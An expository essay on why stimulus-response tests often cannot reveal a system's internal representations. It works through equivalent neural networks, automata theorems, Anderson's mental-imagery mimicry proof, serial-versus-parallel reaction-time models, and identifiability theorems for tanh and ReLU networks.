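# Inferring internal structure from behaviour: when input-output tests cannot tell different systems apart

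## What a stimulus-response probe measures

A stimulus-response probe presents chosen inputs to a system and records the responses. Researchers use the relation between the two to infer how the system works inside. For example, a vision scientist who wants to know how the visual system codes colour shows a volunteer pairs of coloured patches and asks which pairs look the same. An engineer who wants to know what a language model has learned sends it several hundred prompts and tabulates the answers.

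Psychologists once doubted that anyone should infer internal structure from behaviour. Behaviourism, the dominant school of academic psychology in the 1950s, tried to explain human conduct through links between stimulus and response alone. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) recounts how behaviourism failed to explain how people learn language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and how the field turned to mental representation in the 1960s. They think most research on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) still rests on the behaviourist assumption. Researchers who drop that assumption face a problem that behaviourists could ignore, because systems with quite different internal structures can give the same responses.

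### The chain from stimulus to conclusion

Between a stimulus and a response lie three steps. The input encoding is the format in which the stimulus reaches the system: pixels for an image classifier, signals from the cone cells of the eye for human colour vision, tokens (short pieces of text) for a language model. The hidden representation is the pattern of internal states that the system takes on for each input. The readout turns that pattern into an output. Write s for the stimulus, e for the encoding, h for the step that produces the hidden representation and r for the readout, and the response is

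y = r(h(e(s))).

The experimenter adds a step at each end of this chain. The first is the stimulus set, the inputs actually used, which are nearly always a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The last is the analysis, the model or scoring rule that converts stimuli and responses into a claim about the hidden representation h. That claim therefore also depends on the stimulus set, the encoding, the readout and the analysis, and an error about any of these four can be mistaken for a discovery about h.

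Researchers partly choose where one step ends and the next begins. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, divide the brain into an encoder, which produces the activity in some region of interest, and a decoder, which uses that activity to guide behaviour. If a researcher instead studies the next region along, the processing between the two regions becomes part of the encoder rather than the decoder. They also warn that some connections between brain areas skip stages and others run backwards, so part of the route from input to output may bypass any single region.

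Two of the terms have more than one meaning. In machine learning, a "probe" is usually a model that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find a mapping between that activity and some feature of interest. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines it this way. Such a probe needs access to the hidden states, whereas a stimulus-response probe uses only inputs and outputs. The meaning of "representation" is even less settled. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that people may require of a representation: that an internal state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it comes in a usable format, and that the system actually uses it. A hidden representation in the broad sense has to meet only the first requirement.

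### Inverse problems and identifiability

Computing the responses of a known system is a forward problem. Probing is an inverse problem because it infers causes from effects, as a geophysicist does when estimating the density of buried rock from the pull of gravity at the surface. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) gives the three conditions for an inverse problem to be well-posed: a solution exists, it is unique, and it is stable, meaning that a slight error in the data changes the solution only slightly.

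A quantity is identifiable, given a set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same observations also have the same value of that quantity. Maclaren and Nicholson take this definition from the literature on causal inference. For a stimulus-response probe, the observations are pairs of stimulus and response, and the quantity is whatever the researcher wants to know about the inside of the system, such as how far apart the hidden states for two stimuli lie. The quantity is not identifiable if even one pair of systems satisfies the assumptions and gives the same responses but differs in that quantity.

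All the systems that a given kind of measurement cannot tell apart form an equivalence class. Data from a probe can show which class a system belongs to, but a researcher needs another kind of measurement or a further assumption to determine which member of the class it is.

A unique answer cannot always be found in practice. Maclaren and Nicholson show that there is always a rule for recovering an identifiable quantity from perfect knowledge of the data, but that the rule's result may change abruptly when the data change slightly. Such a rule is of little help with real responses, which contain noise.

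### Systems that agree on every input

Two networks can both return the sum of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, but store different values in their hidden units. A "plain" network stores x₁ in one hidden unit and x₂ in another, and its readout adds them. A "mixing" network stores the sum x₁ + x₂ in one unit and the difference x₁ − x₂ in the other, and its readout copies the sum and ignores the difference. For the input (3, 1), the plain network stores (3, 1), the mixing network stores (4, 2), and both return 4. No input can tell the networks apart by their outputs, because both return x₁ + x₂ for every input.

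The distances between hidden states still differ between the two networks. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the plain network's states are √2, or about 1.41, apart. The mixing network's states are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart.

Every distance between hidden states in the mixing network is exactly √2 times the corresponding distance in the plain one, so the representational geometry (the pattern of these distances) is the same apart from scale. A researcher who compares only relative distances would find no difference between the two networks. But a "stretched" network that stores x₁ + x₂ and 3(x₁ − x₂), and again reads out only the sum, has different relative distances from the plain network.

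| Pair of inputs | Plain | Mixing | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 6 |

In the plain network, the state for (0, 0) is closer to the state for (1, 0) than to the state for (1, 1). In the stretched network, it is closer to the state for (1, 1). The factor 3 could be any nonzero number, so the equivalence class contains infinitely many networks, and we cannot tell from the outputs which one produced them.

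Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use the general method behind this example. In a network with linear layers, the hidden states can be multiplied by any invertible matrix Q, which replaces them with weighted sums from which the original values can be recovered exactly. Multiplying the readout weights by the inverse of Q cancels this change, so the output stays the same. In the mixing network, Q has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden states of nonlinear networks can also change without affecting the output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, built networks that compute exactly the same function while their hidden geometries are almost uncorrelated.

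*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the full picture shows the network's whole behaviour. One network came out of an open-ended evolutionary search. Kumar and colleagues trained the other to reproduce its skull by conventional gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. Each hidden neuron also yields a picture, since its activity varies from pixel to pixel. In the evolved network these pictures build up the skull from orderly parts, while in the trained one they look fragmented and tangled.

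In the sum example, the responses still identify some things, including the function x₁ + x₂. A strong assumption allows further inferences. If the network has just one hidden unit and a linear readout, its hidden state must be the sum, up to scale and a constant shift, and this determines the relative distances. But the responses cannot be used to check whether the network has one hidden unit or two. The mixing network's spare unit carries information about the difference in a usable format, but the readout never uses it, so it does not affect the output.

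### Systems that agree only on the inputs tested

When x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, the formulas |x₁ − x₂| and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ both give 0 if the numbers are equal and 1 if they differ. This is the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR). At (0.5, 0.5), however, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. The formulas also have different meanings. The first is the distance between two numbers. If x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of two independent events, the second is the probability that exactly one of them happens. For example, the probability that exactly one of two fair coins lands heads is 0.5.

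The ambiguity here comes from the choice of stimuli, and a better choice removes it, though simply adding more may not. On the square whose corners are the four original inputs, the two formulas agree along all four edges and disagree everywhere in the interior. An experimenter can therefore tell them apart by testing a single interior point, but not by testing even a million points on the edges.

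Training can produce this kind of ambiguity without anyone designing it. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, each with two hidden neurons, on the four XOR cases, with inputs coded as −1 and +1 and different random starting weights. Of these, 296 reached the target accuracy, and they sorted into two families of 140 and 156. In their simplest form, one family responds to the difference between the inputs and the other to their sum. Both get the four training cases right, but their idealised versions give opposite answers at the centre of the square, which no network saw in training.

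If systems give the same outputs only on the inputs tested, an experimenter can still distinguish them by finding a stimulus to which they respond differently. No such stimulus exists if their outputs match on every possible input, so the experimenter needs another kind of evidence. A finite record of responses may not be enough to determine which case applies.

Experiments on brains have the same limit. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a researcher who can tell from activity in a brain region whether a person is looking at one particular photograph of a cat or one of a dog. This success shows only that the region holds some information about the two images. The two photographs also produce different patterns in the retina, which does not sort images by animal. To support the claim that the region distinguishes cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the method on photographs of other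 cats and dogs.

### Errors from the input encoding and from the analysis

The input encoding can also mislead by removing differences between stimuli. Suppose the format passes on only the sum of the two numbers. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both arrive as 1, and the system responds to them identically. An experimenter who overlooks the format may conclude that the system has learned to disregard order, when in fact the format removed the order before the input reached the system. Similarly, lights with different spectra can look identical because they produce the same cone signals. Formats can also create differences. If a system receives numbers as strings of digits, the strings for 1000 and 1001 are nearly the same and those for 999 and 1000 are quite different, although the numbers in each pair are one apart.

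The analyst's model affects the last step, interpreting the data. Suppose an analyst has a large table of inputs and outputs from one of the adding networks but doesn't know which one. If the analyst describes each stimulus by x₁ and x₂ and fits a weighted sum, the fit is perfect, with weights 1 and 1, and the analyst would naturally conclude that the system stores two quantities and adds them. A colleague who describes the same stimuli by their sum and difference also gets a perfect fit, with weights 1 and 0, and concludes that the system stores the sum. Each would have reached the same conclusion whichever network had produced the table, so the structure they report comes from how they described the stimuli.

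Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly warn that fitted weights in brain research are hard to interpret when the predictors correlate with one another or when the fitting procedure favours some weights over others. They recommend comparing many models instead of celebrating the success of one. This is good advice when the models predict different responses, but the two descriptions above predict the same responses, so comparing their predictions cannot distinguish them.

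### Why the inside matters when the outputs agree

A difference that never shows in the output can be ignored for some purposes, but it matters when someone damages, retrains or extends the system. Removing the second hidden unit makes the plain network return x₁ instead of the sum, but leaves the mixing network's answers correct. Kumar and colleagues found a comparable difference when they varied individual weights. The more orderly networks allowed meaningful variations on the picture far more readily than the tangled ones. They suspect that similar disorder hampers generalisation and further learning in large models, but this remains a hypothesis because their evidence comes from networks that draw one picture each.

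Kriegeskorte and Douglas hold that understanding a brain function means knowing what information the brain processes, in what format, and how the format changes from stage to stage. Behaviour alone leaves much of this unknown. For example, someone bitten by a German Shepherd may become nervous around other large dogs. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, point out that such behaviour could come from a general memory that merges several experiences, or from separate memories that the brain retrieves together when a new dog appears. They caution against equating the behaviour with either mechanism.

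Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask much the same question about neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the field's aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information across its layers to produce behaviour. Davies and Khakzar place this aim within the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, which distinguishes what a system computes, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical medium that implements them. The plain and mixing networks compute the same thing using different representations, so a complete record of their outputs shows what they compute but not which representations they use.

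Researchers who interpret neural networks can look inside them, which vision scientists often cannot do with the systems they study, but looking inside does not by itself produce a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, and for each circuit an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Such tiny networks may be unrepresentative of large ones, though they also found thousands of valid circuits in part of a bigger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They suggest that whether having several explanations is a defect depends on what an explanation is for, and that incompatible ones may be tolerable if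 each allows people to predict and control the network.

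## Proofs that different mechanisms can behave identically

Mathematicians and psychologists have proved that the ambiguity found in the adding networks affects whole classes of mechanism. Their proofs also show which extra assumptions would remove it.

### Moore's theorem

The earliest of these proofs concerns finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states and a fixed table that gives its next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. In the version that the American mathematician Edward Moore studied in 1956, each state also produces an output. The state is like a hidden representation, except that it can depend on the whole history of inputs, not only the latest one.

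Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given exactly the same results. These machines respond differently from the original to some series of inputs that the experimenter has not tried, so a further experiment would tell them apart. The result holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine and gives each a different series of inputs.

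A combination lock shows why the theorem holds. An experimenter types on a box with ten digit keys and a lamp, and the lamp stays dark throughout the experiment. The box may be a dummy with one internal state that never lights the lamp, or a lock that lights it only after one particular sequence of digits. If the experimenter pressed at most 50 keys in any run, a lock with a 51-digit combination would also have stayed dark. A longer experiment could rule out that lock, but not one with a combination longer than the new runs.

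The same reasoning applies to machines that do respond. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, points out that a table of moves worked out from finitely many observations may be the machine's whole table or only part of a larger one. Observation can therefore set a minimum on the number of states but never a maximum. If pressing 7 lights the lamp after one history of inputs but not after another, the two histories must have left the machine in different states. The machine may also have states that these tests don't reveal. Fields adds that we can still build and test models, as long as we don't assume that they are complete.

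If the experimenter knows in advance that the machine has at most n states, a finite test is enough. Two candidate machines have at most 2n states between them. We can group these states by the output they show, then repeatedly split any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, until no more splits are possible. If every state showed the same output, the machines would behave identically, so we can assume there are at least two groups at the start. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, and there can never be more than 2n, so the splitting ends within 2n − 2 rounds. This means that if any input sequence separates the two machines, a sequence of at most 2n − 2 symbols does. For a machine with two keys and at most ten states, it is enough to try all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sequences of 18 presses, starting from the same state each time.

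The bound has to come from a source other than the responses, and a finite test may still take too long to carry out. A lock with a twelve-digit combination needs only about thirteen states to track how many correct digits have been entered. But there are a trillion possible combinations, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 years.

The experimenter also needs to start the machine from the same state each time. Suppose a machine has three states, A, B and C, which all show the same output. One key sends A and C to the same next state, and the other key sends A and B to the same next state. If the experimenter has only one copy, and it starts in A, whichever key they press first permanently erases the difference between A and one of the other states, even though the other key would have revealed it. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*,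 describe this failure to recover the initial state as the main conclusion of the work that followed Moore, and report that physicists have used it as a model of quantum uncertainty. The same problem arises with people, because there is only one copy of each volunteer and an experimenter cannot return them to the state they were in before the first trial.

### The smallest machine for a given behaviour

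Suppose the experimenter knows the machine's response to every possible input sequence. This removes the uncertainty in Moore's theorem, and the Myhill-Nerode theorem covers this case. Rabin and Scott state it in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) for machines that read a string of symbols and output yes or no.

Two strings x and y are equivalent if, for every string z, the machine answers yes to xz exactly when it answers yes to yz. According to the theorem, some finite automaton can produce a given pattern of answers if and only if this relation divides all strings into finitely many classes. The proof builds such an automaton, using the classes as its states. It starts in the class of the empty string, and reading a symbol s takes it from the class of x to the class of xs. It answers yes in the classes whose strings should get a yes.

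A machine that answers yes when a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, and no otherwise, needs two states. The strings 11 and 0 are equivalent because both contain an even number of 1s, so adding the same continuation to each gives the same answer. There are only two classes of equivalent strings, even and odd, so two states are enough. One state is too few because a one-state machine would give every string the same answer.

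This construction gives the fewest states possible for a machine with the same behaviour, and any other machine with equally few states differs only in what its states are called. Calude and colleagues proved a similar result for automata without a designated starting state, using only the machines' responses. Researchers have since based tests of language models' "world models" on the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

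But the real machine need not be the smallest one. A machine that counts 1s in a cycle of four, and answers yes at counts 0 and 2, behaves exactly like the two-state machine. It has separate states for 0 and 2, but the difference between them never affects an answer, much as the difference inside the mixing network never affected its readout. Calude and colleagues also draw two ten-state automata that behave alike, even though no way of matching each state of one to a state of the other preserves the moves between states, whichever automaton you start from.

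Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore identifies the distinctions that every machine with that behaviour must make. If two strings are not equivalent, they must leave the machine in different states. To conclude that the machine makes no other distinctions, the experimenter has to assume that it has no superfluous states, which no response can confirm. Even the smallest machine is unique only up to the names of its states. The even state could be a raised switch, a voltage or the written word "even". A debate in psychology in the 1970s was about differences of this last kind.

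### Anderson's mimicry proof

The debate was about mental imagery. Most people can picture their living room and count the windows. Some psychologists held that such an image is stored in a code with the spatial layout of a picture, separate from the code for words. Others held that the mind stores both visual and verbal information as propositions, abstract units that can be true or false, such as "the window is left of the door". In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone could never show which view was right. He had earlier defended propositions, but he rejected the standard arguments on both sides.

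His proof starts from the point that a representation predicts nothing until a theory also says what processes use it. He divides those processes into three. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another. Decoding, D, turns the final one into a response, so it corresponds to the readout. The simplest chain gives the response

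R = D(T(E(S))).

Now take a second kind of representation and a one-to-one map f that assigns each representation of the first kind a counterpart of the second. Because f never gives two representations the same counterpart, an inverse map f⁻¹ leads back. Anderson requires that a computer could in principle calculate both maps. The second theory then uses these processes, where ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first:

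- E* = f∘E: encode the stimulus as before, then translate the result into the new format.
- T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹: translate back, transform as before, and translate forward again.
- D* = D∘f⁻¹: translate back, then respond as before.

Putting the three together gives

D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S))).

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it, so the response is the same for every stimulus. A longer chain of transformations cancels in the same way. The invertible matrix that turned the plain adding network into the mixing one is a special case in which f consists of weighted sums.

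The new format must preserve every distinction in the old one. A description that lists the lines in a picture but leaves out their lengths cannot replace the picture, because pictures that differ only in those lengths would get the same description and f would have no inverse. Anderson thought this condition was easy to meet in the imagery debate, since both sides generally accepted that propositions can express all the information in a picture.

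### Rotating a letter in two formats

Anderson applied the construction to an experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, which suggested that they were turning a picture in their heads.

Anderson's picture model represents a letter internally as a grid of 1s and 0s that marks which squares the letter fills. The model rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid of the upright letter and outputs "yes" if the two match closely enough.

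In the propositional model, the letter R is a list of statements describing its six strokes, their lengths, the angles at which they meet and the direction of each key point from the letter's axis (for example, 90 degrees for one point and 270 for another). Turning the letter changes only the directions. Carrying out T* literally would mean rebuilding the grid from the list, turning it and writing a new list, but the model can get the same result by adding a few degrees to each direction. It then compares the list with a stored list for the upright letter.

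Suppose that each step turns the letter by 5 degrees and takes 10 milliseconds. A letter tilted by 60 degrees then needs 12 steps and 120 milliseconds in either model, and a letter tilted by 120 degrees needs twice as long. Anderson argues that these small steps are no less arbitrary in the picture model than in the model that uses a list of numbers. The list could be changed to upright in one jump, but a grid of 1s and 0s doesn't have to be turned gradually either.

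The proof extends to reaction times in general because the systems described by the two theories go through corresponding states in the same order. The theories predict the same times if each step in the second system takes as long as the matching step in the first. Without a simple shortcut like adding degrees, T* needs three operations in place of one, so Anderson has to assume that the second system's basic operations run faster. He grants that knowledge of the brain's physiology could rule this out, but in 1978 he saw none that did.

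### The replies

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusion. He challenged the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and he denied that a propositional model is equally credible just because it can account for data that support images. He also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

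He has a point about particular theories. One theory might hold that images are coarse grids, so that small details blur together, while a rival holds that people remember a list of facts and lose some of them whole. The grid theory predicts that people will lose small details first, while the list theory allows someone to remember a tiny scratch on a table and forget the lamp beside it. No one-to-one map connects the two theories, and a memory experiment could decide between them. But a defender of propositions could propose a list with one statement for each square of the grid, which would blur exactly as the grid does. So experiments can refute a specific theory without refuting the general claim that the code is propositional. Anderson agrees that experiments can refute specific theories. He writes that many models make different predictions, and that refuting one model also refutes all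 its equivalents.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of picture theories, attacked the proof in 1979 on other grounds. He restates his argument in *Rules and Representations* (1988). Two theories may predict the same reaction times, but in one the times come from an equation added for the purpose, while in the other they reflect the number of operations the process performs. Pylyshyn thinks any working psychologist would prefer the second. A theory of cognition should explain how a person arrives at a response, not just match the responses and their times.

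Pylyshyn calls theories that produce the same input-output behaviour by different mechanisms weakly equivalent. Strong equivalence requires the steps in between to correspond too. The philosopher David Buller illustrates the difference with an example from Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One program that does this computes

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

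and another computes the same product but adds 2n − n at the end. Flanagan would accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, objects that they make incompatible claims about which states the computer passes through, so at most one can be true of it.

It is less clear that this distinction defeats Anderson's proof. On Buller's definition, two procedures are strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs, every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the moves between states correspond. Anderson built his mimicking theory to have these properties, with f supplying the counterparts. If the propositional model changes the directions in a single operation, it is strongly equivalent to the picture model, even though it uses a list and the picture model uses a grid. If it rebuilds the grid at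 every step, it passes through extra states and is not strongly equivalent.

So the dispute depends on which operations a mind can perform in one step. Pylyshyn calls this fixed set of basic resources the functional architecture, and distinguishes it from the rules and representations that run on it. Knowing the architecture would rule out many candidate mechanisms, but Anderson's proof also applies to any attempt to infer the architecture from answers and response times alone.

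Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His original paper had already addressed the complaint that one theory predicts a result while its mimic is only adjusted to fit it. He agreed that a successful prediction is evidence, but said it supports the combination of representation and process that produced it, because the same representation with different processes would have predicted something else.

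### Simplicity and processing cost

Anderson thought some equivalent theories deserve more belief than others. To choose among them, he turned to parsimony (the preference for simpler theories) and efficiency (the assumption that the mind does not waste effort). He hoped these might show whether people use one code or several, though not whether a given code is pictorial or propositional.

Parsimony favours a single code if the same laws govern words and pictures, because the theory then needs only one set of laws. Anderson and a colleague had found that learning extra facts interferes with memory in much the same way for faces and for verbal descriptions, and that the two kinds of material interfere with each other. Work by Cooper and Peter Podgorny seemed to be evidence against shared laws, because people matched complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, whereas more complex verbal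 material appeared to take longer to match. A single-code theory can reproduce this difference only by assuming that the mind works below its full speed on verbal material. Anderson called that assumption outrageously inefficient, though he also doubted that the experiment had made the complex shapes as hard to tell apart as it should have.

A theory with a single mental code is simpler, but Anderson favoured three codes when he considered efficiency. The original version of the programming language LISP had only lists, and a later version, INTERLISP, added arrays for grid-like data and strings for sequences. Lists can hold all three kinds of information, but using them for everything makes some computations far slower. By analogy, Anderson found it compelling that a mind that handles scenes, speech and abstract facts would have three codes. Simplicity and efficiency are both reasonable criteria,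 and neither depends on any particular response.

Buller rejects efficiency as a guide because the brain may not be efficient. He cites a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed volunteers lists of one to six digits. Sternberg then asked them whether another digit had been on the list. Reaction time grew steadily with the length of the list but did not depend on where in the list the digit had appeared. Sternberg concluded that people search the whole list even after they have found the digit. Buller takes this as evidence of waste at a very basic level. That does not quite follow, because stopping to check after every comparison could take longer than making the extra comparisons. But this uncertainty also counts against Anderson's criterion, because nobody can tell which procedure is efficient without knowing how long each operation takes.

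### Reaction times and the serial-parallel problem

Many models of cognition do not include time. *The Place of Time in Cognition* (2020) notes that a model of categorisation may leave out how long a judgement takes, and that psychologists use reaction times widely although their role in theory is disputed. Reaction times add a second measurement to each response, but they are evidence about mechanism only if we also assume how time relates to processing, for example that more operations take longer.

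Anderson, citing a 1974 paper by the mathematical psychologist James Townsend, lists "serial versus parallel" with "image versus proposition" as a question that behaviour may not be able to decide. In serial processing, people work on items one after another, while in parallel processing they work on all of them at once. The question arises even for Sternberg's digits, where the same added time for each extra digit looks like a sign of serial processing.

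A small example shows the difficulty. Two items, A and B, enter separate parallel channels. Each channel finishes at a rate of 10 items per second, and its finishing time follows an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of finishing in the next instant stays the same however long the work has already gone on. Each item takes 0.1 seconds on average. The chance that a given channel is still working after t seconds is e^(−10t), so the chance that both are is

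e^(−10t) × e^(−10t) = e^(−20t).

The first item to finish therefore takes 0.05 seconds on average, a rate of 20 per second. The work the other channel has already done does not shorten its remaining time, which averages 0.1 seconds because its rate is still 10 per second.

A serial process could pick A or B at random, work on it at a rate of 20 per second, and then work on the other at 10 per second. It would finish its first item after 0.05 seconds on average and its second after 0.15, the same as the parallel process. The full probability distributions also match. The probability density for A finishing at time a and B at a later time b is 10e^(−10a) × 10e^(−10b) in the parallel case and ½ × 20e^(−20a) × 10e^(−10(b−a)) in the serial case, and both equal 100e^(−10(a+b)). An experimenter therefore couldn't tell the two processes apart even by recording exactly when each item finished, which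 is more than a button press reveals.

A parallel process can also imitate a serial process that works at a constant rate, without slowing down after the first item. Suppose the parallel process shares a fixed capacity of 20 items per second among all unfinished items, and whenever one finishes, the rest take over its share. An item then finishes every 0.05 seconds on average, so a list of n digits takes n × 0.05 seconds, as it would if a serial process checked one digit at a time. If people wait for every comparison to finish, the position of the digit makes no difference either. Sternberg's straight line therefore does not show that people search a list one digit at a time.

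### Factorial experiments

Later experiments can separate serial from parallel processing by changing how hard each item is. Suppose an experimenter makes each of two items either fast or slow to process and measures reaction times for all four combinations. Processing times are again exponential, with a mean of 100 milliseconds for a fast item and 200 for a slow one. The serial process now works at a rate that depends only on the item it is processing. The table gives the mean processing times in milliseconds. The last column adds the times for "both fast" and "both slow" and subtracts the times for the two mixed combinations.

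| Process | Both fast | One slow | Both slow | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both items needed | 200 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Parallel, both items needed | 150 | 233 | 300 | −17 |
| Serial, first item enough | 100 | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| Parallel, first item enough | 50 | 67 | 100 | +17 |

In a serial process, each slow item adds its own delay whether or not the other item is slow. In a parallel process that needs both items, the two delays partly overlap, so slowing the second item adds less time than slowing the first. In a parallel process that needs only one item, a single slow item adds little delay because the fast one usually finishes first, but two slow items delay the response more because neither is fast. The time people take to see the display and press the button cancels out of the contrast, as long as item difficulty does not affect that time.

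In 1995, Townsend and Nozawa developed this idea into a general test that uses the whole distribution of reaction times instead of the averages. At any time t, let d(A) be how much more likely item A is to be unfinished when it is slow than when it is fast, and define d(B) in the same way. For independent parallel channels, the contrast between the chances that the whole process is unfinished is d(A) × d(B) if one item is enough, and −d(A) × d(B) if both are needed. Neither difference is ever negative, so the contrast never changes sign, whatever the distribution of finishing times. For a serial process that stops after one item, the contrast is always zero. If a serial process needs both items, the contrast can change sign over time, but its positive and negative parts cancel out.

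The serial process with rates of 20 and 10 can no longer match the parallel process as easily. When one item is fast and the other slow, it would have to process its first item at 15 per second, whichever item that is, and start with the fast one two times out of three. But when both items are fast, it processes the first at 20 per second. The time it spends on a fast item would then depend on the difficulty of an item it has not yet started. The test excludes this by assuming selective influence, meaning that each item's difficulty affects only that item's processing time.

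The predictions depend mainly on this assumption. Parallel channels that share capacity violate it, because when one item takes longer to finish, the other must wait longer to take over its share. The predictions for parallel processing also assume that the channels run independently and that, at every moment, a slow item is at least as likely as a fast one to be unfinished. An experimenter can partly check the assumptions by confirming that making either item harder shifts the whole distribution of reaction times later. Failing this check casts doubt on the assumptions, but passing it does not prove selective influence, because making one item harder could slow the processing of both.

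## What a neural network's input-output function fixes and leaves open

In the mimicry proofs, the rival mechanism can be almost anything. A researcher who knows that a system is a particular type of neural network has far fewer rivals to rule out. For some types, knowing the outputs exactly is enough to work out every weight. But when a network has spare neurons or interchangeable directions, much of its internal structure can't be determined from its outputs.

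### Uniqueness theorems for smooth networks

A neuron in a standard feed-forward network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant (the threshold) and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved a uniqueness theorem for networks with one hidden layer, and in 1994 Charles Fefferman published a proof for any number of layers. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, outlines the 1994 proof for networks whose activation function is the S-shaped curve tanh(x/2). If two such networks meet certain conditions and give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons in each layer, and the same weights and thresholds, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output.

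One change that preserves the network's outputs is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections. The other is to reverse the sign of a hidden neuron's threshold and of every weight into and out of it. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the threshold and incoming weights flips the sign of the neuron's output, and reversing the outgoing weights cancels that flip. Neither change alters the distance between any two hidden states, so under these conditions the outputs also determine the representational geometry of every layer.

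The conditions exclude networks for which the claim is plainly false. If all the weights are zero, the output is constant whatever the architecture. If two neurons in a layer have the same threshold and the same incoming weights, they always have the same activity, and the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Fefferman and Markel therefore require that all weights and thresholds differ from zero and that no two thresholds in a layer have the same absolute value. They also forbid certain simple ratios between weights, a condition that comes from their proof.

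The proof extends the network's function from real inputs to complex ones. For real x, tanh(x/2) always lies between −1 and 1, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers πi, −πi, 3πi, −3πi and so on. These points are its poles. A first-layer neuron with a single input t, weight w and threshold θ has poles at

t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w, for every whole number m.

In the complex plane these points form a vertical column that crosses the real axis at −θ/w, with neighbouring points 2π/|w| apart. The column's position and spacing therefore determine the neuron's weight and threshold up to a shared sign. For example, a neuron with w = 2 and θ = 1 and one with w = −2 and θ = −1 both have a column at −0.5 with a spacing of π.

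The first-layer neuron's activity becomes enormous near one of these poles, which makes each neuron in the next layer pass through infinitely many of its own poles. These second-layer poles therefore cluster around each first-layer pole, third-layer poles cluster around those, and so on. The number of levels of clustering gives the number of layers, and the pattern at each level gives the weights. The ban on simple ratios makes it possible to distinguish the columns of poles that belong to different neurons. Without it, one neuron could have its poles at the odd numbers and another at the even numbers, and together they would look like a single neuron with a pole at every whole number.

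The exact values of a function built from tanh over any small continuous range of inputs determine the function everywhere. This does not help much in practice, because a tiny error in the values can change the poles completely. For example, a hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of one billionth has a full column of poles, but in a network with one hidden layer it never changes the output by more than a billionth. So the weights are identifiable, but no experimenter could recover them this way from measured outputs.

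### ReLU networks

Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a neuron's total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The function of such a network consists of flat pieces joined along creases. If there are two inputs, we can draw these creases on a plane. A first-layer neuron's crease, where the neuron switches on, is a straight line. A second-layer neuron's crease bends where it meets a first-layer crease, because the first-layer neuron's switching changes what the second layer receives. We can therefore tell from the bends which neuron comes first.

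*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has some weights that the function determines completely, apart from reordering the neurons and rescaling them. Rescaling means multiplying everything that enters a neuron by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Slightly changing any of these weights gives another network with the same property. Earlier theorems compared a network only with others that met the same technical conditions, whereas this one compares it with every network of the same architecture.

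Unlike a change of sign, rescaling a hidden neuron alters the distances between hidden representations. If one of two hidden neurons becomes ten times more active and its outgoing weights shrink to a tenth, the output stays the same, but two inputs that differ only in that neuron's activity end up ten times further apart. So even a ReLU network whose weights are identifiable in this sense does not have an identifiable representational geometry.

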